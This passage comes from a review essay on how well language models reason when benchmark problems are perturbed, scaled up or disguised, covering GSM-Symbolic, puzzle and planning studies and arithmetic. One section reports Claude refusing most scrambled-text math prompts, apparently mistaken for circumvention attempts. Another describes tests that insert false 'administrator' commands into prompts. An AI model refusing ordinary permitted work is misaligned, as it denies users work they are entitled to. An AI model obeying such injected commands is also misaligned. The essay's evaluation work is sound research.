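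Długosz and colleagues found a significant change in 8 of the 20 models before they allowed for the size of the numbers. The new problems tend to have larger numbers. In one published template, the original problem has 62 toys and the new versions have between 100 and 500. When the researchers allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

The eight models also seemed to fail for different reasons. Phi-2 no longer did worse on the new problems when it could write a program to do the arithmetic, so its weakness was probably calculation. Gemma 2B recovered when the worked examples in its prompt listed the known quantities before solving, which suggests it had been losing track of them. Długosz and colleagues thought that only Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a mathematics model, were relying purely on patterns from their training data. They inferred these causes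 from behaviour alone, and every model they tested was small and old.

### Clauses that only seem irrelevant

The statistical criticism does not overturn the irrelevant-clause result, because Ivanova and colleagues found a significant drop for every model. But a significance test cannot show whether the clauses were really irrelevant. One of Mirzadeh and colleagues' questions asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins, "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably take the "if" to mean that the donation matters.

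*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tests this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its set of clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them irrelevant. It rejected, for example, a statement that three of a basketball player's three-point shots were later ruled to be two-pointers. On the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. On the 117 irrelevant clauses, it fell by at most 2 points, which was not statistically significant.

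The GPT-4o in this test was the 2024 version, so progress since then cannot explain why its drop disappeared. Ambiguous clauses are a more likely cause. But GPT-5.5 may also have rejected clauses that a careful person would have ignored. Claude kept 36% of the clauses when it was the judge, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the two models often disagreed, although the drop was negligible with either judge. With only 117 questions, the test could also have missed a real drop of a few points. Ambiguity also doesn't explain o1-mini's answer about the kiwis, which was plainly wrong because small kiwis still count as kiwis.

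### Unfamiliar rules and unlikely answers

Two studies from 2023 changed how familiar a task was while trying to keep its difficulty the same. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues) took 11 tasks that models did well and changed a rule that people normally take for granted. One task was addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. To add 35 and 46, one first adds 5 and 6, which makes 9 plus 2, so one writes 2 and carries 1. The answer is 82, compared with 81 in ordinary arithmetic. Other tasks used a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, or a chessboard on which the knights and bishops had swapped places.

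A model might fail such a task because it has not understood the new rule. To check this, Wu and colleagues added a much simpler question about the rule, such as which number follows another in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse on the full tasks than on the ordinary versions. However, it did better than chance on most of the full tasks, so it was not only reciting memorised answers.

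It is hard to be sure that the changed tasks were equally difficult. Wu and colleagues concede that base 11 requires an extra digit and that sums in base 9 tend to have more digits. But models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use often, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. Familiarity therefore seems to have mattered, not only the difficulty of leaving base 10. Giving the models up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap with base 10 but did not close it.

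In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted this kind of failure from how models are trained. They reasoned that a system that learns by predicting the next word should do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when the answer was an unlikely string of words. When asked to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones.

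GPT-4 was also better at common tasks than at rare ones. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

GPT-4 could have made these errors while still using the cipher. Suppose that decoding the letters favours the right sentence over a wrong one by 4 to 1, but the wrong sentence is 10 times as common in ordinary text. Together, these make the wrong sentence more likely, by 10 to 4. People similarly guess familiar words when they read bad handwriting. They would not need to guess if they could make out every letter, so the effect shows that GPT-4 was unreliable at decoding and filled the gaps with likely text.

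In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues found that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks. But it was still more accurate when the task or answer was likely, and it used fewer reasoning tokens in those cases.

### The Robust Reasoning Benchmark

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, avoided the problem of larger numbers by leaving the mathematics untouched. They took problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students, and rewrote the text in 13 ways:

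| Kind of change | Versions |
|---|---|
| Altered words | "not not" before numbers and adjectives; words swapped for their opposites; words inside meaningless wrappers |
| Two problems mixed together | alternating lines, words or characters |
| Reversed text | order of sentences; order of words; letters within each word |
| Text laid out on a grid | zigzag; around the edge of a rectangle; back and forth along rows; down and up columns |

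The prompt explained how to undo each change except "not not", which needs no explanation. Golikov and colleagues also wrote a program to reverse each change and checked that it restored the original text, which confirmed that no information had been lost.

The test covered eight models, three closed and five open-weight. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost 3% accuracy on average and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while the open-weight models lost up to 54%. Most models did well on altered words, but the open-weight ones did badly on reversed text and grids. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along rows, while Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 16%. When the text ran down and up columns, Gemini fell to 65% and Qwen3 to about 1%. These versions may have been so difficult because splitting words into single characters gives a model very different tokens from the ones it usually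 processes.

All eight models learned largely by predicting text, so GPT-5.4's result makes it hard to blame the open-weight models' failures on that kind of training alone. The results also don't show that the open-weight models reason badly about mathematics, because a model that cannot restore the text cannot attempt the problem. Asking the models only to write out the restored text would have distinguished failures to restore it from failures to solve the problem. Wu and colleagues' simple questions served a similar purpose. Golikov and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if it reached a limit of 32,000 tokens. On one grid task, Nvidia's Nemotron 7B wrote 27,000 tokens on average and solved nothing, so some of its attempts may have reached that limit.

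Golikov and colleagues call the changes trivial for a person with pen and paper, but they report no results from people, and reading a long paragraph in columns may not be trivial. A model that can run code could undo most of the changes with a short program, as they did.

#### Refusals counted as failures

Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, nearly as much as the worst open-weight model, but for a different reason. It refused most of the prompts that rearranged characters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that a safety filter misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to get around Claude's restrictions, but they did not test this explanation.

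Their charts mark refusals separately, but the average counts them as wrong answers. Suppose a model refuses a fraction $r$ of the problems and gets a fraction $a$ of the rest right. Its reported score is $(1-r)a$. If it had answered everything, its score could have been anywhere from

$$(1-r)a \quad\text{to}\quad (1-r)a + r.$$

A model that refuses half the problems and solves 95% of the others scores 47.5%, but it could score as high as 97.5% if it attempted them all. Someone who saw only the average would think Claude and Nemotron 7B had much the same weakness.

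A refusal is still a failure for a user who needs an answer. But a tester who wants to know whether Claude can solve the problems should report refusals separately and try to prevent them, for example by explaining that the scrambled text is part of a reading test.

#### Several problems in one context

Golikov and colleagues also ran a test that required no decoding. They gave models several unrelated problems in a single prompt, asked for all the answers, and scored only the last one. Every open-weight model did worse on the last problem when others came before it. The closed models were less affected, but because of the cost they were tested with only one or four problems per prompt.

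The proposed cause is that earlier work distracts the model. When a transformer produces a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to one. Golikov and colleagues measured these weights in some of the smaller models as the models solved the fourth of four problems. In the middle and later layers, between 10% and 16.5% of the attention went to the three finished problems.

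This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because some attention to earlier text may be harmless. To show that this attention causes the errors, researchers would have to block it and see whether accuracy recovers. A simpler possible explanation is that all the problems shared one limit of 128,000 tokens, so a model that wrote a lot about the first ones had less room for the last. A harness can avoid both difficulties by giving the model each problem separately.

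### Perturbations graded by severity

Most of these studies apply each change at a single strength, so they do not show how strong a change must be before a model fails. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) uses the same 100 original problems as Mirzadeh and colleagues but changes them in seven ways, each at five strengths. Six of the changes keep the answer the same: rewording, typing errors, formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra background and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the model should say so instead of giving a number.

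A language model generated 5,673 changed problems, of which 4,473 passed automatic checks. Golsefid then looked for each model's collapse point, the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems. OpenAI's o4-mini got 98% of the originals right, so its collapse point would be the first level where it scored below 78.4%.

The four models differed in which changes made them collapse, and a single average would have hidden this. Neither o4-mini nor Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash collapsed at any level of rewording, typing errors, formatting, irrelevant sentences or extra background. The small, older GPT-4o mini collapsed at the lowest level of irrelevant sentences. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the weakest of the four on the original problems, handled irrelevant sentences but collapsed at the second level of typing errors.

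Performance collapsed in all four models when the prompt contained conflicting instructions. These ranged from mild suggestions, using words like "perhaps", to false commands presented as coming from an administrator. The two stronger models collapsed only with the strongest instructions. These results may reveal little about the models' reasoning, because the problem and the false command arrived in the same prompt. A model that obeyed the command may still have understood the arithmetic, since which instruction it should follow depends on their authority.

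The models also did badly on problems with impossible premises. They recognised missing information 92% to 95% of the time, but the three larger models flagged only 7% or 8% of the impossible premises and otherwise did the arithmetic. They did this even though the prompt explicitly told them not to invent an answer in such cases. Phi-4-mini flagged 47%, but it was also the worst at ordinary arithmetic, so this test seems to measure readiness to object more than ability to reason. GPT-4o mini, one of the four models tested, also graded the answers, and Golsefid notes that nobody checked a sample of its grades against human judgement.

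All four models are small or well behind the current frontier, so the study is better evidence for the value of grading perturbations than for the limits of the best models.

### What a drop in accuracy says about reasoning

Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that they would not expect such variable results from a school pupil who understood the mathematics. They did not test any pupils, and Ivanova and colleagues point out that people also make arithmetic errors and miscopy numbers. Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse under unfamiliar rules if they were short of time. They think that with enough time people could still apply the rules, and that the models lacked this ability. Testing this would require giving people the same changed problems and plenty of time.

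Faulty problems can lower a model's score even when its reasoning is sound. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes an experiment in which small models did far worse on mathematics problems with an invented rule. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the changed problems and judged about 95% of them solvable. Even a perfect solver would therefore lose about 5 points, but that is far too little to explain the models' drop. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models can work out what characters in a story believe. Most of the better-trained model's remaining errors came from edits that had left the right answer unclear.

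A large drop is therefore much stronger evidence of pattern matching than a small one. Suppose we start with even odds on whether a model reasons or only matches familiar patterns. If 60% of reasoning models and 80% of pattern-matching models would show a five-point drop, seeing one raises the probability of pattern matching to just 57%. If 2% of reasoning models and 30% of pattern-matching models would show a 60-point drop, seeing one raises it to 94%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a small drop is compatible with either view.

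The two views are also hard to distinguish. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that models may match abstract reasoning steps as well as particular words. A pupil who has learned to multiply trays by rolls per tray is matching an abstract pattern too when they do it with new numbers. For this reason, Wu and colleagues treat reasoning and reciting as the ends of a continuum. The question then is how unfamiliar a problem can become before the model's method stops working.

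The specific wrong answer is often better evidence of this than the size of the drop. If a model still answers 22 when the baker makes 17 trays of 8 rolls and sells 94, it has probably recited the original solution. If it answers 41 instead of 42, it has more likely made an arithmetic slip. A model that gives 81 for the base-9 sum has added in base 10. When GPT-4 had to decode "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a rare version of the cipher, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which reads like a normal English sentence but gets most of the letters wrong.

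## Puzzles and planning tasks of rising difficulty

Perturbations show whether a model's method still works when the wording or numbers change. To see how large a problem the method can handle, researchers make one kind of puzzle bigger step by step and note the size at which accuracy falls. The rules stay the same, so an unfamiliar topic can't explain the fall. Testers can also generate new puzzles as needed, and a short program can check every move of an answer.

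The best-known example is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time, never puts a larger disk on a smaller one, and has to rebuild the whole stack on the third peg. To free the largest of $N$ disks, the player must first move the other $N-1$ to the spare peg, and afterwards move them all again to put them back on top. If $M(N)$ is the smallest possible number of moves, then

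$$M(N) = 2M(N-1) + 1, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad M(N) = 2^N - 1.$$

In the Tower of Hanoi, five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575. A simple rule gives the next move at any point, so adding a disk mostly makes the answer longer without making the moves harder.

### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 a team at Apple, including several of the researchers behind *GSM-Symbolic*, published the most widely discussed study of this kind. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles:

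| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $N$ disks to another peg | $2^N - 1$ |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $N$ red and $N$ blue checkers on a line with one empty space | $(N+1)^2 - 1$ |
| River Crossing | Ferry $N$ actors and their $N$ agents across a river; no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there | Roughly proportional to $N$ |
| Blocks World | Rearrange $N$ stacked blocks into a given order | Roughly proportional to $N$ |

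"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary counterpart, V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Most models had up to 64,000 tokens for each answer, made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could not run code.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both scored zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

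The models reasoned more as the puzzles grew larger, but near the point of collapse they began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. The effect was strongest in o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on how well reasoning models can use extra computation.

The researchers also put a method for solving the puzzle into the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size as without it. This is striking for the Tower of Hanoi, because a model given the method only has to follow it. It is less striking for Checker Jumping, where the method was to try every legal move and back out of dead ends, so a model following it would still have to search for a solution.

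Whether the models could solve a puzzle depended on more than the number of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always completed the 31 moves of the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, yet it failed the 11-move River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, often by the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models have fewer worked examples of River Crossing to learn from on the web.

### Were the tests fair?

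*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that appeared within days, attributed the collapse to the design of the tests. Lawsen says Claude Opus wrote most of the paper.

One objection was that the answers were too long. At about ten tokens per move, the full solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, and the 13-disk solution is over the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. Lawsen falls back on the argument that models stop early by choice, citing one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That may explain some unfinished lists, but not the wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the first wrong move typically came within about 100 moves with ten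 disks, and after about 40 or 50 with eight.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection directly. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only the next few moves, then started a new prompt from the resulting position. No single answer was long, but the model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. They also had two copies of the model take turns, which worked less well. The copies struggled with four or more disks and often moved disks back and forth legally without making progress.

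Lawsen was right that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-person boat, and the original study had marked models wrong for failing to find one. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases and pointed out that their models had already failed at three pairs. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions. The model had little trouble with a two-person boat, the size used in the three-pair puzzle, and got 100 pairs across with a four-person boat. It did worst with five pairs and a three-person boat.

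In the river-crossing puzzle, a hundred pairs can cross in a boat for four by a simple routine. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across, which takes 197 trips. Nobody is ever separated from their agent. Five pairs with a boat for three are a harder case, because pairs have to split up and very few sequences of trips are safe. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and a drop in accuracy as it rises would be hard to interpret.

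Lawsen also complained that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, although the scoring program accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest is a much harder problem. Apple's revised prompt no longer asks for it.

The last objection concerned the form of the answer. Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test whether a model can carry out the steps itself. These are different abilities, since a programmer who can write the program in a minute might well slip up when writing out all 32,767 moves by hand. A correct program therefore doesn't explain why the model makes mistakes when listing the moves.

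### How small errors add up

A solution with one wrong move counts as a failure. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it solves a puzzle of $M$ moves with probability $p^M$:

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
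| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% | 66% |

A model that gets 99% of moves right will usually solve the puzzle with five disks and rarely with eight. Plotted against the number of disks, its success rate seems to collapse suddenly, although the model is just as accurate on each move at eight disks as at five. The drop is steep because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. For the same reason, cutting the error rate per move from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 raises the success rate on ten disks from 36% to 90%.

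The early mistakes that Shojaee and colleagues cite are good evidence against a length limit, but small, steady errors would also produce them. At an error rate of 1%, the first wrong move comes after about 100 moves on average, however long the puzzle is. Shojaee and colleagues also observe that Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten. At a steady 1%, both should happen often, since about 40% of attempts go wrong in the first 50 moves and 37% get past 100. A consistently earlier first mistake in larger puzzles would be harder to explain by a steady error rate.

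Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out unlucky sampling by setting DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, so that it always took the highest-scoring token. It still failed at eight disks. With normal sampling it did slightly better, solving 18.2% of attempts at eight disks and failing completely only at nine. This shows that unlucky sampling was not the main cause, but it doesn't rule out small errors in the model's internal calculations. If such an error gives a wrong move the highest score, the model will write that move at temperature zero, whereas random sampling sometimes picks the right one.

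Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, looked for internal errors of this kind. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first $c$ moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks' labels shuffled so that a memorised solution would not help. The prompt included a rule for choosing the disk, based on the position of the rightmost 1 in the move's number when written in binary. Move 12, for example, is 1100, where the rightmost 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as $c$ grew, even though the rule left little to work out.

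They explain this with a model in which small inaccuracies in attention build up over a long text. The total error grows in proportion to the length, and the output goes wrong once the error crosses a threshold. Their general formula has two adjustable numbers, one for the amount of noise ($r$) and one for how many kinds of wrong answer are plausible ($q$). When $q = 2$, it reduces to

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

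This curve falls more abruptly than the one for independent errors. If we set both to give 50% at 100 moves, they compare as follows:

| Moves | Independent errors | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |

According to Raju and Netrapalli, the formula that assumes independent errors fits the data poorly because mistakes within one answer are related. The $p^M$ table is therefore only a rough guide. Their own formula fits well on most of the eight tasks they tested, using about 200,000 prompts, though it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. A good fit doesn't prove that attention is the cause, and a version in which the noise builds up more slowly fits about as well. But the results show that a model can go from near-perfect to almost always wrong without any sudden change in how it works.

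None of this explains why the models reasoned less on the hardest puzzles. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues saw the same drop in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their token totals fell partly because an attempt that goes wrong early also ends early, but the number of tokens per request fell too. The team thinks the model gives up when a puzzle seems too hard, while Lawsen thinks models misjudge how much they can write. No one has tested either explanation directly.

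### Random slips or hard moves

A model that makes random slips and a model that lacks a correct method for certain positions can have the same overall score, but their mistakes should look different. Random slips should be scattered over the whole solution at about the same rate in small and large puzzles, and a second try at the same move should usually succeed. A model that lacks a correct method should fail repeatedly at the same moves, with the same wrong answer each time.

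Voting is a good way to tell these apart. The tester asks for a single move many times and accepts an answer once it leads every other answer by $k$ votes. If the right move comes up with probability $p$ and has only one rival, it wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

When $p$ is 99% and $k$ is 4, the vote picks a wrong move about once in 96 million moves. If $p$ drops to 40%, the right move wins 16% of the time, and more votes lower that rate further.

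In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this method on 20 disks. Each call to the model produced one move, and the harness threw out any reply whose form suggested a mistake, such as the wrong format. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error, using a fairly small model with no reasoning mode. This would have been very unlikely if the model had been wrong more often than right at even a handful of positions. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had also divided up the task, but Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at about eight disks because they used no voting, so one mistake was enough to ruin an attempt.

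Meyerson and colleagues divided the task into single moves themselves, so they tested only whether a model could carry out a plan. Still, the result is much more consistent with random errors than with a breakdown in reasoning at eight disks.

The results are different for Checker Jumping. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) put the best strategy in the prompt and measured the error rate at every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the error rate of OpenAI's o4-mini was at most 8% on every move, with up to 12 disks. In Checker Jumping, it was almost always right at most moves, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour it was wrong more than half the time at a few of them. GPT-5.2, on a low reasoning setting, showed the same pattern with 15 checkers of each colour. Voting across repeated attempts can't correct the errors at those moves, because the wrong move wins the vote.

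The hard moves were mostly different for different models, which suggests that the puzzle itself did not make them hard. Pushkin and Abbé then found a method that solved many of them. When the votes disagreed, their system asked the model to write out eight moves at a time instead of one, started some of these sequences a move earlier, and combined the results. Writing out the moves that followed seems to have helped the model detect its mistakes. With this method o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, which take 195 moves, while single-move calls failed on puzzles with more than 11 of each colour. These errors were therefore not limits in the sense of persisting under every reasonable set-up.

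### Newer models on the puzzles

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles, including Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and three of Apple's four puzzles. Accuracy still fell sharply as the puzzles got harder, and the steepest drop came between the third and fourth levels of difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of all tasks, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved over 70%.

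Which model failed first depended on the puzzle. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. On logic formulas, GPT-5 Pro solved everything up to level six, while most of the others began failing at level three. DeepSeek V3.2, which did badly on many tasks, was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube. If reasoning had a single general breaking point, the models would have ranked more consistently across puzzles.

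Utsho and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse is a sign of pattern matching. But they also give the $p^M$ formula and note that it leads to a sharp collapse, so a model that follows the right method with occasional slips would fail their test for reasoning.

Some of their scores may also reflect how the checking programs work. Nearly every model failed Sudoku even at the easiest level, where the answer had to be a string of 81 characters and any departure from the required format counted as a failure. The checking program for Checker Jumping, by contrast, accepts some illegal moves. It verifies only that a jump passes over an occupied space, so it allows a checker to jump over another of the same colour.

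### Planning tasks that a program can check

The puzzles above are simple examples of planning, or finding a series of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Researchers have studied planning by computer for decades. They usually describe the tasks in a formal language called PDDL, which lists the conditions and effects of each action. For example, a truck can drive from Paris to London only if it is in Paris and a road connects the cities, and afterwards it is in London. A plan to deliver a parcel might be to load it, drive to London and unload it.

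A validation program can step through a plan, check that each action's conditions hold, and confirm that the plan reaches the goal. It accepts unusual plans that are correct and rejects plans that only sound convincing. Classical planners, which are programs that search through possible actions, also solve these tasks, so researchers can compare language models with them instead of relying on a fixed answer key.

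Between 2022 and 2024, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues showed in a series of studies that language models could not reliably solve even simple planning tasks. Their benchmark, PlanBench, includes Blocks World problems with at most five blocks, all solvable in 16 steps or fewer. Performance fell to almost nothing when the researchers replaced the names of the objects and actions with unrelated ones, which suggested that the models had been relying on familiar words. They concluded that language models cannot plan by themselves but can help other programs plan.

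In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have since tested newer models on four sets of PlanBench tasks, two of them with disguised names. Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% to 99% of each set without any help. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did far worse, scoring 49%, 33%, 21% and 7%. These scores are probably a poor measure of GPT-5.4's ability, because the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77% on the same benchmark. When GPT-5.4 only had to translate the tasks into PDDL for a classical planner to solve, the success rate rose to 90% to 100%, so it evidently understood the tasks.

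These scores are also less reliable than scores based on checked plans. GPT-5-mini graded the answers by comparing them with a reference solution, so it may have rejected valid plans that solved the task differently. When La Malfa and colleagues had it grade the same answers three times, the success rate on one set of tasks varied by as much as 12 points. That is a lot of noise, but not nearly enough to explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini.

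### Language models against classical planners

The most thorough test of whether models can plan comes from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), who updated their paper, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, with newer models in 2026. They took eight kinds of task from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new problems of each kind, 360 in all, so that no model could have seen the solutions. The tasks include running elevators, routing delivery trucks and making sandwiches for children with allergies. Many of the problems are far larger than anything in PlanBench. The Blocks World problems have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps.

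Each model had one attempt at each problem and could not use tools. The prompt contained the PDDL files, two solved examples from other kinds of task and a checklist of common mistakes. The researchers counted only plans that passed the validation program. For comparison they ran three classical planners, including two winners from the 2023 competition, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. They then repeated the whole test with every name replaced by a random string:

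| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best language model, solved only 11 more of the 360 problems than Scorpion Maidu, the best planner. Chance could easily produce a lead that small in a single run, so the two performed about equally well. The lead also depends on the mix of tasks, since Gemini was ahead on four kinds and behind on the other four. It did much better at making sandwiches (44 problems against 23) and at collecting spanners to tighten nuts (45 against 30), but much worse at directing planetary rovers (16 against 31). The three planners together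 would solve 253 problems if we could pick the best one for each kind of task in hindsight.

The improvement between generations is much too large to be due to chance. OpenAI released the tested versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 less than four months apart, in April and August 2025, and the score rose from 20 to 205. Corrêa and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI trained GPT-5 specifically on problems that need reasoning. The finding that language models cannot plan was accurate for the models of its day but did not hold for the next kind of model, so similar claims about today's models may not hold for later ones either.

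The models also wrote plans that would have been very unlikely if they made mistakes at the rate suggested by the Tower of Hanoi results. GPT-5 produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator. A model needs to get about 99.96% of its steps right to have an even chance of completing a plan that long. A single success could be luck, since a model with 99.9% accuracy per step would succeed about 18% of the time, but a model with 99% accuracy would almost never succeed.

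#### Recognising a disguised task

Random names make no difference to a classical planner, which doesn't use the meanings of words. With random names, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems and DeepSeek-R1 about two fifths fewer. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer, but it used many more reasoning tokens and sometimes reached its limit of about 65,000. With a higher limit, it might have solved some of the problems it missed.

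Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it often recognized the disguised tasks from their structure alone. It consistently identified Blocks World, the delivery task, a floor-painting task and Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a grid. The disguise may therefore not have prevented it from using strategies for these tasks that it had learned in training.

The model never identified the other four tasks, which makes them the better test. With random names, it solved 134 problems across these four, down from 141, and 97 across the four it recognised, down from 104. Both totals fell by only seven. If recognition had been the main reason for its success with random names, it should have lost far more on the tasks it did not recognise. The model could still have learned general planning strategies from its training data, but that is very different from remembering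 a particular kind of task.

#### Computing cost and shortest plans

The planners need far less computing power. Each ran on one processor core and typically solved a problem in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. Even where a language model solves as many problems as a planner, it uses orders of magnitude more energy. The comparison therefore depends on the computing resources allowed, and the planners might solve more problems if given more than 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory. An advantage of language models is that they can start from an ordinary description of a task, while a classical planner needs someone, or another program, to write the PDDL first.

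Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long, which makes some tasks much easier. In Blocks World, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This method always works and moves each block at most twice, but it wastes moves whenever part of a stack is already in the right place.

Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and classical planners still have a decisive advantage there because some of them search in a way that guarantees no shorter plan exists. A language model gives no such guarantee, and a validation program can't supply one, since it checks only that a plan works. To find out how often a model's plans are the shortest possible, researchers would have to compare them with those of an optimal planner, which can solve only the smaller problems in a reasonable time.

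## Arithmetic, with evidence from theory and from inside the model

Tests with puzzles and plans show where a model's accuracy falls, but usually not why. Arithmetic offers more evidence about the cause, because theorists worked out decades ago how much computation addition and multiplication require, and networks small enough to analyze in detail can learn both. Researchers can therefore compare a model's wrong answers with what its design allows it to compute, and sometimes with the calculation inside it.

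### How well models multiply

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, did much to make multiplication a standard example of what transformers cannot do. They tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on it, and also trained models on multiplication problems with and without written-out steps. They attributed the models' failures to matching surface patterns instead of carrying out the whole calculation. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, so a model can learn to predict it without being able to multiply. GPT-4 failed even on products of two four-digit numbers, as Bai, Pres and colleagues recall in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025).

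By 2025 the result depended mostly on how much working a model could write out. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, gave models 500 multiplication problems with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. They ran several models twice, once with reasoning off or at its minimum and once with as much as the settings allowed:

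| Model | Little or no reasoning | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% correct (21 tokens) | 97.8% correct (8,749 tokens) |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% (22) | 64.2% (5,789) |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 20.2% (12) | 63.6% (6,921) |
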